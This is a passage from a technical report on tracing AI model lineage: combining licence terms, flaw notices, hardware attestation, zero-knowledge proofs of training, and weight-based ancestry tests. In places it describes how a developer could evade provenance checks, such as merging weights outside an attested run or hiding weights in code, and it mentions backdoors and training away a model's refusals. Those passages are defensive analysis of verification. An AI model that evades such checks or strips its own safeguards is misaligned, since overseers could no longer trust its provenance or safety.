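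### The combination rule

People may use a child model only in ways that all its parents allow, and they must fulfil every duty that any parent imposes. The program counts a term only if the licence it comes from reaches the type of change the developer made. For a child made from parents P₁ to Pₙ by a change t:

- uses(child) = uses(P₁, t) ∩ … ∩ uses(Pₙ, t)
- duties(child) = duties(P₁, t) ∪ … ∪ duties(Pₙ, t)

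The intersection (∩) keeps only what the sets share, and the union (∪) keeps everything in any of them. The set uses(P, t) contains every use that P's terms allow after the program excludes terms that don't apply to t. A parent whose terms don't apply to the change therefore rules nothing out. The child's developer can add restrictions to the result but can't remove any. *Composing complex licenses to facilitate contextual resources reuse* (Kieffer, Serrano-Alvarado and Bernelin, 2025) applies the same principle to online material in general.

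Suppose that in the invented family, A's and C's licences both apply to fine-tuning, merging and quantization, and a developer who sets no terms adds no restrictions.

| Model | Calculation | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|
| A | A's own terms | Anything except surveillance |
| B | Same as A | Anything except surveillance |
| C | A's uses ∩ non-commercial uses | Non-commercial uses except surveillance |
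| D | B's uses ∩ C's uses | Non-commercial uses except surveillance |
| E | Same as D | Non-commercial uses except surveillance |

B, C, D and E also inherit A's duty to impose the ban on recipients. It is harder to determine what F inherits, because its developer distilled E, and A's and C's licences may treat distillation differently.

| Does A's licence reach distillation? | Does C's? | Permitted uses of F |
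|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Non-commercial uses except surveillance |
| Yes | No | Anything except surveillance |
| No | Yes | Any non-commercial use, including surveillance |
| No | No | Anything |

A program could not choose between these rows if E's record contained only the combined result, which is another reason to list each term with its source.

In practice, most calculations involve a single parent. In slides for their 2025 position paper, Duan and colleagues put merges at 4% of the derivation links on Hugging Face, compared with 50% for fine-tunes and 33% for adapters. For a fine-tune, the program only has to copy the parent's terms and check that they cover fine-tuning.

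Researchers haven't always favoured taking the intersection of permissions. *Licenses Compatibility and Composition in the Web of Data* (Villata and Gandon, 2012) offered data providers three options: include a clause if any source licence has it, include it only if all of them do, or pick the most constraining version. Under the second option, D would lose the non-commercial restriction because B doesn't have it. In one of the paper's examples, the combined licence permits derivative works although one of the two sources permits only copying. Taking the intersection would exclude derivative works.

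### What a rights language can express

Software can apply the rule only to terms in a format it can read. The best-developed format is the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. An ODRL policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and duties, each tied to an action such as distribution. Constraints limit when a rule applies, for instance by date, place or purpose. A simplified version of A's ban could look like this:

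```json
{
  "type": "Offer",
  "permission": [{ "target": "A", "action": "use" }],
  "prohibition": [{
    "target": "A",
    "action": "use",
    "constraint": [{
      "leftOperand": "purpose",
      "operator": "eq",
      "rightOperand": "surveillance"
    }]
  }]
}
```

A program can find this ban and copy it into B's record, but it can't decide whether a shop that counts its customers by camera is engaged in surveillance. ODRL's standard list of actions, which predates today's open-weight models, includes "derive" but has no separate terms for fine-tuning, merging and distillation. Developers would have to agree on an extension before software could check which changes a licence applies to.

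Kieffer and colleagues wrote a program, CLiC, that combines ODRL licences. It first copies all duties and prohibitions, then rejects the combination if one licence requires something that another forbids. Next it keeps only what every licence permits and removes anything a prohibition covers. In their main example, one licence allows distribution on television and online streaming after 2030. The other allows both until 2050 but forbids television until the end of 2040. The combined licence allows streaming after 2030 and television after 2040, both until 2050.

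The paper's formula for intersecting two permissions keeps only the kinds of constraint that both contain, so anyone who implements it literally could lose a geographic limit that appears in only one licence.

The researchers expect a court to have trouble with a licence that exists only as code, and they suggest generating an English version from ODRL's definitions. Their sample sentence is "the licensee has the inability to exercise commercial use over the resource", which a lawyer would probably want to edit. For lineage records, it is safer to treat the original licence as the authority and the code as a summary of it.

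### ModelGo and MG Analyzer

*ModelGo* (2024), by Duan, Li and He, introduced a tool for finding licence problems in machine-learning projects and tried it on five cases of reuse. It identified two weaknesses in chains of licences. Some licences don't clearly let recipients sublicense the work, and some let the owner revoke the rights, which puts every derivative at risk.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, describe its successor, MG Analyzer. The user writes a short description of a project, listing the models and datasets, their licences and what the developer did with them. The software turns this into a graph and works out three things:

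- which works the result contains or depends on
- what each licence calls the result, for example a derivative
- which permissions each step requires

It then lists notices, warnings and errors, which depend on whether the developer plans to keep the result private, share it or sell it.

The licence rules cover nine types of action, including "distill" and "generate". In both, the output contains no part of the original, but a distilled output performs similarly, while a generated output may perform differently. If F's developer describes the work as distillation, more licences will apply to F than if they describe it as generating text and then training on it.

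To test common licences, the researchers described a project that combines two models and sells either access to the combined model or text it generates. The table leaves out warnings about using a software or content licence for a model.

| Licence of the source models | Selling access as an online service | Selling generated text |
|---|---|---|
| GPL and AGPL, combined | Must disclose source code | No restriction found |
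| AGPL, one unmodified model | No restriction found | No restriction found |
| Creative Commons non-commercial, combined | Not allowed | No restriction found |
| ModelGo open-source licence | Must disclose source code | No restriction found |
| ModelGo non-commercial licence | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Duan and colleagues conclude that developers can easily circumvent Creative Commons licences, the GNU General Public License (GPL) and the AGPL, a GPL variant that also covers modified software offered over a network. "Circumvent" is a strong word for the results in the last column, since the GPL is generally meant to leave a program's output unrestricted. The tests also reflect only the researchers' own reading of each licence. The researchers didn't compare the results with lawyers' opinions, and two of the licences they tested were their own.

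The paper's real-world case resembles F. SmolLM-360M-Instruct, released under Apache 2.0, was trained partly on conversations generated by Llama 3.1. MG Analyzer issued six notices and six warnings about the project, including a warning that anyone using the conversations must follow Meta's use restrictions. Neither the dataset's card nor the model's card mentions these restrictions. The researchers accept that lawyers could argue either way about whether the restrictions apply to the model itself, because its developers may have distilled Llama 3.1 or may only have used its text. The warning about the dataset is also debatable if Meta's policy covers only the Llama materials, as the wording of the Llama 4 licence suggests.

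MG Analyzer needs an accurate description of how developers made a model, and its creators say they can't use it on a large scale because such descriptions are lacking. Signed lineage records could supply them. Han and colleagues also see little support so far for connecting legal rules to chains of several models, so they built their own tool.

Licences written for models would also be easier to encode. Duan and colleagues drafted nine with a law firm, using options such as attribution, non-commercial use and responsible use. All nine state how they treat actions like distillation. But they aren't finished. In *ModelGo Attribution-OpenSource License, Version 2.0*, Duan (2025) acknowledged to reviewers at the Open Source Initiative that some clauses were poorly drafted or broke the Initiative's definition of open source.

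### Where the rule fails

A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to use the same licence and add no further restrictions. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same model, and one releases the result under the GPL while the other uses OpenRAIL-M, which forbids certain uses. Anyone who publishes a merge of the two must pass on OpenRAIL-M's use restrictions, but the GPL doesn't allow them to be added. No licence satisfies both requirements, so the program should report a conflict instead of a list of terms. Whoever made the merge could still use it privately, or ask one of the owners for separate permission.

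CLiC avoids the problem by assuming that no source licence has such a clause, while MG Analyzer reports an error. If two copyleft licences conflict, MG Analyzer picks one to continue the analysis and also reports an error. Some pairs are compatible, including the GPL and AGPL in the test above.

Many licences forbid using a model to cause "harm". If two parents' licences define harm differently, software can't compute the overlap. It should copy both clauses word for word, with their sources, and leave the decision to a person. Custom licences add more wordings to compare. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) reports that people used one online generator to create more than 300 custom AI licences within a year. Standard labels can also be too vague. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) points out that labels such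 as "gpl" or "cc" don't identify the version, and versions differ in what they require.

**Terms that depend on the user.** Meta's Llama 4 licence withholds rights to the multimodal models from companies based in the European Union and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. So a company in Texas may be allowed to use a file that a company in Munich may not. A record has to carry the condition itself, and software can apply it only if it knows who the user is. ODRL can express limits based on a user's location or size, but a user can lie about either.

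**Missing parents.** Finding another parent can only shrink the set of permitted uses or add duties. If the known parents already forbid a use, the answer stays "no" even if more parents are found, unless an owner grants an exception. A "yes" is provisional until the list of parents is complete, so the program needs a third answer, "unknown".

A missing licence raises the same problem, and existing tools handle it in different ways. Villata and Gandon treat a missing permission as a reason to refuse. MG Analyzer, where its rules allow, assigns works without a licence the Unlicense, which permits everything. Assuming permission helps the analysis finish, but a company deciding whether to sell a product should not rely on that assumption.

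Restrictions that come from training data are often unknown. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues describe all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model under Apache 2.0 that 1,656 GitHub applications use. Nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no declared licence, and three have share-alike terms. If dataset licences also apply to models trained on the data, nobody can be sure what this model's users may do. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, so most of the others look clearer only because their developers disclosed less.

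### Licences that change after release

Changing a model's licence doesn't necessarily change the rights of people who already have the model. When the owner of Terraform, a tool for managing servers, replaced its open-source licence, other developers could build their own version, OpenTofu, from the earlier code because the old licence still applied to it. More than 140 companies moved to OpenTofu within six weeks of the licence change.

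A developer who downloaded A before its owner tightened the terms may likewise have more rights than one who downloaded the same file afterwards. The lineage record should therefore include the date and a hash of the licence text the developer received. If an owner relaxes a licence, the program can recalculate the terms of every descendant.

Some licences let the owner revoke rights or require users to install updates, and MG Analyzer warns about both. Revocation could legally affect everyone from B to E, but weights stored on someone's disk have no mechanism for receiving updates or disabling themselves.

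A new version of a model family may have a different license from earlier versions. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) found in November that Hugging Face listed a Gemma 4 model under Apache 2.0. That license doesn't release fine-tunes of earlier Gemma models from Google's older terms. The record has to identify the exact release, since "Gemma" alone could refer to a model under either set of terms.

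### Flaw notices and withdrawals

Suppose A's developer discovers a backdoor in A a year after release. They could add a notice to A's record and sign it again, which would warn people who download A from then on. But people who already have A, or a model made from it, would still have the old record.

A live registry could reach more of them. A user's software would hash the weights and send the hash to the registry, which would return any signed notices about that model. Renaming a copy would not hide it, because the hash stays the same. But E's hash is unrelated to A's, so the registry could return A's notice to E's users only if it had the records linking E to D, D to B or C, and B or C to A. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 7% of downloads are of models at least two derivations deep, and a registry that checked only direct parents could miss notices relevant to those models'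 users.

| | Notice inside the record | Live registry |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found after download | Missed | Found, if the registry has the lineage |
| No internet connection | Still readable | Needs a saved copy of the list |
| Registry shut down | No effect | No new notices |
| Privacy | Nobody learns who checks | The operator can see which models people check |
| How someone could evade it | Delete the record | Change one weight, which changes the hash |

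Some web browsers now download a compact list of revoked website certificates and check it locally, because looking up each certificate online told its issuer which sites people visited. A model registry could publish its notices the same way, which would protect users' privacy and keep the check working during an outage.

A copy on a computer that never goes online gets no new notices under either design. Its owner has to load an updated list by hand, as some organisations already do with security patches. The record could include a date after which users should check for new notices, which would tell offline users when their information is out of date but would not force them to check.

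It therefore makes sense to use both. The record would contain the terms, the flaws known at release and the registry's address, and the registry would add later news. Each notice needs a signature, since otherwise a competitor could report an invented flaw. A notice about a flaw in A should warn the developers of its descendants only that their models may be affected, because fine-tuning or distillation could have removed the flaw. B's developer could then test B and sign a reply. Software suppliers already exchange such replies in a format called VEX, which marks a product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

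Records of withdrawn datasets need equally careful wording. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under an MIT license label until the Danish Rights Alliance forced its withdrawal in 2023. The withdrawal did not change models already trained on it, including Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT. Jewitt and colleagues argue that applications built on such models inherit a risk of takedown or relicensing. They cite *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which offers limited support because the court objected to how Anthropic acquired and kept pirated books, not to the training. A registry could report that a model's ancestor was trained on a withdrawn dataset without declaring the model unlawful.

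### What a child should not inherit

A child model should not inherit its parent's safety results as its own. Han and Takahashi tested Llama fine-tunes in 2026 and found that their scores ranged from well below that of Meta's Instruct model to somewhat above it. This supports the rule in Chae and colleagues' template that each finding applies to only one release.

The same applies to benchmark scores, certifications and safety badges. If a laboratory certified A, putting its badge on B would wrongly suggest that the laboratory had examined B's weights. An exact copy can keep the results, since its hash matches. A copy in another file format can also keep them if someone verifies that every number is the same and that the new software runs the model in the same way. A quantized model needs at least some new tests.

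Bad test results should be treated differently from good ones. If model A readily helps with cyber-attacks, users of its derivative B should be told so until someone tests B, since a false alarm is easy to check. A's refusal to help is only weak evidence about B, because B's developer may have trained the refusals away.

Many developers of derivatives could not afford to test them thoroughly. A record can instead link to A's results, identify A as the model tested, and mark B "not retested". B's developer could then spend a small budget on the tests that A failed or those most relevant to the new training data.

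## Can anyone prove that a model was made as its record says?

A signed record can be false, but outsiders can check some records by repeating the work. They can merge B and C again to check D, or quantize D again to check E. However, Liu and Tsai's results show that even an honest repeat may not match the original exactly.

B's record is harder to check because B's developer fine-tuned A on data that may be confidential, and nobody can repeat the training without that data. Researchers have tried to solve this problem with processors that sign a record of the training, mathematical proofs that the calculation is correct, and logs detailed enough for someone else to rerun parts of the work.

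### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the computer's owner can't read or alter. The processor hashes the software when it starts and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Someone elsewhere can then check which software is running without trusting the owner. On recent Intel servers, the protected area can be a whole virtual machine, so developers can use ordinary training software. The systems below use this technology to document how a model was made, though developers could also use it to withhold weights from unapproved users.

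Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system from Intel's research labs that produces a signed statement for each stage of a model's development. Suppose B's developer rents a computer that runs Atlas from a cloud company. The system works as follows:

1. It hashes A's weights, the fine-tuning data, the training code and the settings.
2. It consults a transparency log to check that A's hash matches the registered one and that A has a valid attestation.
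3. It checks the computer's hardware, firmware and software, then runs the training in the protected area.
4. When the training ends, it hashes B's weights. It signs a record of the inputs, the output and the software with a key generated inside the protected area.
5. It puts the hash of A's attestation in B's, which links the two, and adds B's attestation to the log.

Atlas includes a link for every input that passes its checks, so D's attestation could link to both B's and C's. To check D, a user confirms the signatures, compares the hashes, examines the processor's statement and follows the links back as far as their policy requires. The prototype stores its records in C2PA's format and uses an extended version of Sigstore's log.

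Like a build platform's record, this record is harder to falsify than one D's developer types in, but the developer could still merge B and C elsewhere and bring the result into the system as a model with no history. Spoczynski and colleagues write that the log makes it possible to detect undeclared dependencies, but this is true only of dependencies that pass through the system.

The researchers tried Atlas on two fine-tuning projects, one using BERT, an early language model, and the other using a search-ranking model built on base models with about two billion weights. In what they call preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Checking time grew in proportion to model size, though saving earlier results cut it by up to half. The main gap is that Atlas does not attest graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in training large language models.

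*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) fills that gap by combining an Intel protected virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100, a GPU that can sign a statement about its own configuration. For a fine-tune, a single signed statement covers the type of change and the hashes of the parent, child, tokenizer, training data and settings. B's developer could publish this statement without publishing the data.

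The data needs special treatment. Training software usually leaves a large dataset on disk and reads examples in random order, so someone could hash the dataset, then alter an example before the software reads it. PAL*M instead hashes each example, together with its position in the dataset, at the moment the software reads it. It then multiplies the hashes together, using arithmetic that keeps the result to a fixed length:

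H = h(example 1, position 1) × h(example 2, position 2) × …

The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, so an honest run gives the same H no matter how the software shuffles the data. Altering an example or moving it to a different position changes H.

Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned adapters for three models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights, on about 52,000 examples. Hashing and signing increased the fine-tuning time by between 0.1% and 2.3%. For Llama-3.1-8B, with the data on disk, the time rose from 258 minutes to 262. Quantizing the same model took 13.5 minutes instead of 12.9. The baseline runs also used the protected virtual machine, so these comparisons exclude its overhead. Spoczynski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which that overhead was under 10% for models such as Llama 2.

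The researchers tested PAL*M on one GPU and left training across many computers for future work. Hardware for larger models is becoming available. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that encrypt the links between GPUs and between the GPUs and the main processor. A remote user can check Intel's and NVIDIA's statements together before trusting the whole system. PAL*M also defines a modified model as having only one parent, plus an optional adapter, so D's developer would need to add a definition for merging. The researchers designed PAL*M to make such additions easy.

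### What hardware attestation relies on

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust that the chip maker built the processor correctly and kept its keys secret. Chantasantitam and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can extract keys by observing side effects of a processor's work, such as timing. Someone who stole a signing key could attest to training that never took place.

Both teams also exclude physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the wires between the processor and its memory. This exclusion matters more for lineage than for most uses of protected processors. Companies usually use them to guard data against a cloud provider, but here the person with a reason to lie may own the computer. An attestation from a large cloud company's data centre is therefore more convincing than one from a server in the office of B's developer.

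Someone also has to read the training program, because its hash identifies it but doesn't show what it does. A dishonest developer could hide part of C's weights in the program's code. PAL*M's users compare the hash with a list of approved values, so they have to trust whoever compiled the list. The researchers used a formal verification tool to confirm that nobody can forge or replay PAL*M's statements if the hardware works as intended.

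### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The developer first publishes commitments, short values that fix the weights and data without disclosing them. Software then produces a proof that the calculation on the committed values is correct. Nobody needs a special processor or has to trust the developer's computer.

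Most of the work in training a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that table Z is the product of tables X and Y. Each entry of Z should then satisfy:

Z(u, v) = Σ X(u, w) · Y(w, v), summed over w

Software turns each table into a polynomial, a formula that also has values between and beyond the table's entries. If any entry of Z is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials, and different polynomials of low degree have the same value at very few points. The verifier picks a random point from an enormous range, so a false claim almost certainly fails. The commitments let the developer prove the values at that point without showing the verifier the tables. For functions that don't reduce to adding and multiplying, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

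Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving that it gave a particular answer. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training takes far more computation, each step depends on the one before, and many of the choices are random. *zkDL* (2023) reported proofs that took less than a second per update for a network with 10 million weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which combines the proofs of every update into one. The combined proof is 1.36 MB, and a verifier can check it in about a tenth of a second, however long the training lasted.

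Producing the proof is slow. For an image-recognition network with 10 million weights, Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each update, though later papers put the figure at about 15. Even at 15 minutes, proving a run of 10,000 updates would take 104 days, and Llama-3.1-8B has 800 times as many weights.

### Proofs for fine-tuning

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, reduce the work by proving only the training of adapters, which leaves the parent's weights unchanged. B's developer would follow these steps:

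1. Publish a hash of A, a commitment to the dataset and a hash of the training plan, which includes the settings and the rules on which examples are allowed. A third party can record all three before training starts.
2. Select examples for each update. The developer can use a public random seed, so that others can repeat the selection, or keep the selection secret and prove that every example belongs to the committed dataset.
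3. Prove that each update to the adapter follows from those examples and the plan.
4. Combine the proofs of all the updates into one.
5. Publish B with the combined proof, which anyone can check against the values from the first step.

On a server with up to four GPUs, proving one update took 16.8 seconds for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size, with texts of 2,048 tokens. The final proof was about 4 MB and took less than 0.2 seconds to check. At 16.8 seconds each, proving 10,000 updates would take about two days. But Akgül and colleagues don't name the base model or give its size, so it is hard to estimate the time for a particular model.

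In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) name their models, which have between 3 and 13 billion weights. For one update based on a single training example, producing the proof took 122 to 249 seconds, preparing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and verification took less than four seconds.

For the smallest of these models, the total was 4.6 minutes. If each of the 52,000 examples in PAL*M's test took that long, the proof would take more than five months. PAL*M fine-tuned and attested a larger model in under four and a half hours. Developers could probably shorten the proof by proving several examples together, but they would have to shorten it a great deal to match PAL*M's time.

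Some recent work has turned to an easier problem. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call a proof of full training "prohibitively expensive at Transformer scale" (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models) and prove a finished model's test score instead. The auditor chooses the test material after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't train the model on the test. The developer then proves the score without revealing the weights. Proving the main parts of this calculation took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights.

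A method like this could support a claim about a secret model's safety, but it isn't evidence of lineage. It can show that B scores better than A on some test, but many models unrelated to A would also score better. For an open-weight model, users can run the test themselves.

### What the proofs cover

In Akgül and colleagues' standard design, the proof shows that every update is correct to within a margin of error. The margin is needed because proof systems work with whole numbers, so the software rounds the weights and approximates some functions. The researchers argue that a cheat can't exploit the margin because it applies to each update separately, but thousands of small deviations in the same direction could still add up. The approximations also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

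When many participants train one model on their own data, the design has a coordinator check only a sample of their updates. In a simulation with 200 participants, checking 10% of updates detected planted violations, such as altered settings or forbidden data, with more than 99% probability within two rounds.

The proof can also cover rules about data. Each example in the committed dataset has a label for its source and licence, and the developer can prove, for instance, that no more than 5% of the examples in each pass had a medical label. But a person or a program had to attach the labels, and the proof would still be valid if F's developer had labelled E's answers as text written by people. A system called ZkAudit, which the survey describes, partly addresses this by letting auditors request further calculations after the developer has committed to the data and weights. Auditors could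 then search for suspicious examples without seeing the whole dataset.

### Transcripts that someone else can rerun

Jia and colleagues proposed the oldest of these approaches, proof-of-learning, in 2021. The developer saves the weights at intervals during training and records the data and settings used in between. A verifier repeats the training for some of those intervals and checks whether the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced a related idea, proof-of-training-data, in which a developer tries to convince a verifier that particular data produced a model.

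Later researchers identified weaknesses in proof-of-learning. Akgül and colleagues note that a dishonest developer can manipulate the log or choose which states to save. The method also needs a lot of storage. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) estimates that it would need 9.2 MB per training step even for a small task. Llama-3.1-8B takes up 15 GB, so 1,000 saved copies would fill 15 TB, although a developer who trains only an adapter could save just the adapter each time.

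The verifier must also allow for rounding differences between computers, which gives a forger some leeway. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* controls these differences so an auditor using different hardware can reproduce the run. In one test, training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5. For one update of the kind of network used to test Kaizen, the method was 220 times as efficient as Kaizen's proof.

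However, the auditor has to see the data and repeat the whole run. That may be acceptable for B, since fine-tuning a moderately sized model takes a few hours on one GPU and a confidentiality agreement could protect the data. For A, it would mean paying for the original training again.

Two systems from 2026 combine partial reruns with protected processors. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, a company fine-tunes a model for a client on ordinary hardware. It divides the calculation into blocks, stores the state at each boundary and gives the client a hash of it. The client can later choose blocks for a protected processor to recompute. This lets the company prove its work without revealing the weights or buying special GPUs.

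*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) splits the work in a similar way for training that adds random noise to protect people's privacy. A protected processor holds the model and adds the noise, while an unprotected GPU does most of the arithmetic. The processor recomputes a random sample of the GPU's results to check them.

How much a sample reveals depends on how widely the developer cheated. If a verifier checks a share q of the blocks, and k blocks are false, the chance of finding at least one is roughly:

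1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A verifier who checks 10% of the blocks has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one false block if 50 are false, but only a 10% chance if one is. This is a serious weakness for lineage because a merge takes a single step. B's developer could pause the fine-tuning, average C's weights into the model and continue honestly. If each block covers the whole model, only the one containing the merge would be false. A verifier who can see the saved weights should start with the intervals in which they changed most, but one who has only hashes can't tell which those are.

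### How the methods compare

| | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Full rerun | Sampled rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | An identified program turned these inputs into this child | Every update followed the declared plan, within a margin | The declared data and settings produce this child | The rechecked blocks are correct |
| Who can check it | Anyone | Anyone | An auditor who sees the data | The client who received the hashes |
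| Cost | Up to 2.3% more time for fine-tuning, plus the cost of the protected mode | 4.6 to 13.4 minutes for one example | About as much as the training | Storage, plus the blocks rechecked |
| Model size | Up to 8 billion weights, on one GPU | 3 to 13 billion weights, for one update | Any that the auditor can afford to retrain | Any whose saved states the company can store |
| Whose honesty it relies on | The chip maker, anyone with physical access to the computer, and whoever approved the program | Nobody's for the calculation; the developer's for labels on the data | The auditor's | The maker of the protected processor |

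For a fine-tune on confidential data, hardware attestation is currently the most practical choice. A zero-knowledge proof requires less trust, and B's developer might prefer it if the result had to convince a rival or a court, but only for a short run. Developers can also combine the two, using a protected processor to attest to the software that selects the examples and a proof to verify the arithmetic. Akgül and colleagues tried running the selection software in a protected processor, which added 3% to 6% to the time.

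### Developers who stay silent

All these methods need the developer's cooperation. If B's developer publishes no attestation, proof or transcript, a verifier has nothing to check. An outsider would have to examine the finished model for signs of its ancestry, which is a different kind of evidence. The developer also has to prepare before training, because a processor can't attest to training it didn't run. The millions of models already online would have to be trained again to get an attestation.

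A developer can also provide accurate evidence that leaves out an earlier step. F's developer could attest that F was trained on a particular file of conversations without mentioning that E wrote them. Every value in the attestation, including the file's hash, would be correct. To show E's role, the developer would also have to attest to how the file was created, which PAL*M's statements about individual answers would allow.

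The methods are therefore most useful to developers who want to prove how they made a model. A company that fine-tunes models for hospitals could show a customer which model it started from and which data it used. A developer accused of copying a competitor's model could answer with an attestation, if it had made one when it trained the model.

Casper and colleagues see a role for proof of training where a model passes through many hands, but they expect it to be useful for safety only "in niche applications", even if researchers solve its current problems. They describe zero-knowledge proofs as computationally prohibitive for training models with billions of weights on trillions of pieces of data. People would also need new infrastructure to issue, store and check the certificates. Existing research mostly covers simple facts, such as whether the training data included certain material,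 but many safety techniques involve procedures that are hard to express in a form that software can verify.

Their point about the computation required applies mainly to zero-knowledge proofs and to large models trained from scratch. Most derivatives are fine-tunes or adapters, and PAL*M's results suggest that hardware can attest to many of those with little extra computation. Their overall judgement still seems right, because the developers who cause the most concern, such as someone who trains away A's refusals and releases the result under a new name, have the least to gain from proving where their models came from.

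## How can a lineage be found when the record is missing or false?

If E's developer publishes no lineage record, or a false one, anyone who wants to know where E came from has to examine E itself. Researchers have built three families of lineage test. Weight comparisons need the files of both E and its suspected ancestor. Output tests need only a model's answers, so they also work on a model kept on a company's own servers. Watermark tests look for a pattern a developer planted in the weights before release.

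All of these methods produce a score or a probability, not a certain answer. In published experiments, they make few mistakes on ordinary fine-tunes but are less reliable on distilled models. Even a low error rate can produce many wrong results when someone tests every model on a platform.

### The centred residual signature

The simplest test compares two models' weights number by number. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) found that this test separated related models from unrelated ones without error when nobody had disguised them. The paper proposes an alternative, the centred residual signature, that holds up better against some disguises.

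Most language models are stacks of blocks. Each block receives a list of d numbers, computes a correction and adds it to the list. In the simplest case, two tables of weights, W_in and W_out, produce the correction. The test works as follows:

1. For each block, multiply the two tables to get a square table, M = W_out · W_in.
2. Subtract the average of M's diagonal from every entry on the diagonal.
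3. Scale the result so that its overall length is 1.
4. Compare matching blocks of the two models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones.
5. Average the similarities over all the blocks.

Training makes the diagonal stand out in any network of this design, so even two unrelated models look alike in this respect. Without the subtraction, a test could mistake this resemblance for ancestry. A made-up block with d = 2 shows the effect.

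| Model | M, row by row | After subtraction | Similarity to A without subtraction | Similarity to A with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 / 0, 5 | −1, 1 / 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, a fine-tune of A | 3.1, 1 / 0.1, 4.9 | −0.9, 1 / 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| An unrelated model | 4, 2 / 1, 2 | 1, 2 / 1, −1 | 0.81 | 0 |

The example exaggerates. In the small models that Thakur and Khoury trained, subtraction reduced the similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

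To decide whether a suspect model is related to A, the tester first scores A against several independently trained models of the same design, then against the suspect. The suspect counts as related if its score is higher than all the others. Thakur and Khoury tried this on 45 pairs of language models whose history they knew. Each model had about 30 million weights.

| What the second model is | Average score |
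|---|---|
| Quantized copy | 0.999 |
| Copy with an adapter merged into its weights | 0.998 |
| Fine-tune | 0.980 |
| Copy with 30% to 70% of its weights removed | 0.937 |
| Distilled student | 0.002 |
| Independently trained model | 0.003 |

The test made no errors, but all 45 pairs involved just three original models. The researchers also compared Llama-2-7B with public models. Meta's chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, a well-known fine-tune, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 much further, scored only 0.336, still far above the seven independently trained models, which scored at most 0.0004.

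The gap is convincing, although seven comparison models support only a weak formal guarantee. By the test's formula, an unrelated model would beat all seven at most one time in eight. A stronger guarantee would require many more independent models with Llama 2's dimensions, and for a model with an unusual design, there may be no independent models of matching dimensions.

The test requires both models to have the same number of blocks and the same width. It also gives the same score in both directions, so it doesn't show which model is the parent. B and C would score highly against each other because both inherit A's weights, even though neither descends from the other.

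### Knowledge evolution

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, try to identify the direct parent. They start from the idea that a parent's knowledge should equal what the child kept plus what fine-tuning changed. To represent the change, they build an artificial model with these weights:

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

Here θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the supposed parent and child, and θ₀ is the parent's weights before its own training. The researchers gave the same inputs to the parent, the child and the artificial model. For language models, they used 300 prompts and collected five answers to each. Software converts each model's answers into a list of numbers, and a small network combines the child's list with the artificial model's. The score is the cosine similarity between this combination and the parent's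 list. The researchers trained the network on pairs of models whose relationship they knew.

The score falls with each generation. In families of image classifiers, parents typically scored 0.83 to 0.88, grandparents 0.54 to 0.57, great-grandparents 0.39 to 0.45, and unrelated models 0.2 or less. A threshold of 0.3 therefore identifies relatives up to three generations apart, while a threshold of 0.7 identifies parents.

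On language models from Hugging Face, the test detected 97% of true relationships in a Llama 3.1 family and raised false alarms on 2% of unrelated pairs. In a Qwen 2.5 family, the figures were 99% and 1%. An earlier method based on weight similarity detected about 80% in both families and raised false alarms on 33% and 21% of unrelated pairs. For image classifiers and image generators, the new test detected at least 98%, with false alarms on no more than 3%.

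The language-model results are limited by small collections of 27 Llama derivatives and 51 Qwen derivatives. Because Meta has not published the weights Llama 3.1 had before training, Shang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 itself as θ₀ and its fine-tunes as the parents. The Llama result therefore shows that the test can link a model to a particular fine-tune of Llama 3.1, not to Llama 3.1 itself. In the invented family, anyone could use A's weights as θ₀ to test whether a model came from B, but they would need the initial weights from A's developer to test whether it came from A.

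The paper also includes a theorem that an unrelated model cannot satisfy the equation between the parent's knowledge and the child's. The proof assumes that the difference between unrelated models lacks the structure that fine-tuning creates. This assumption is close to the theorem's conclusion, so the measured error rates are better evidence.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

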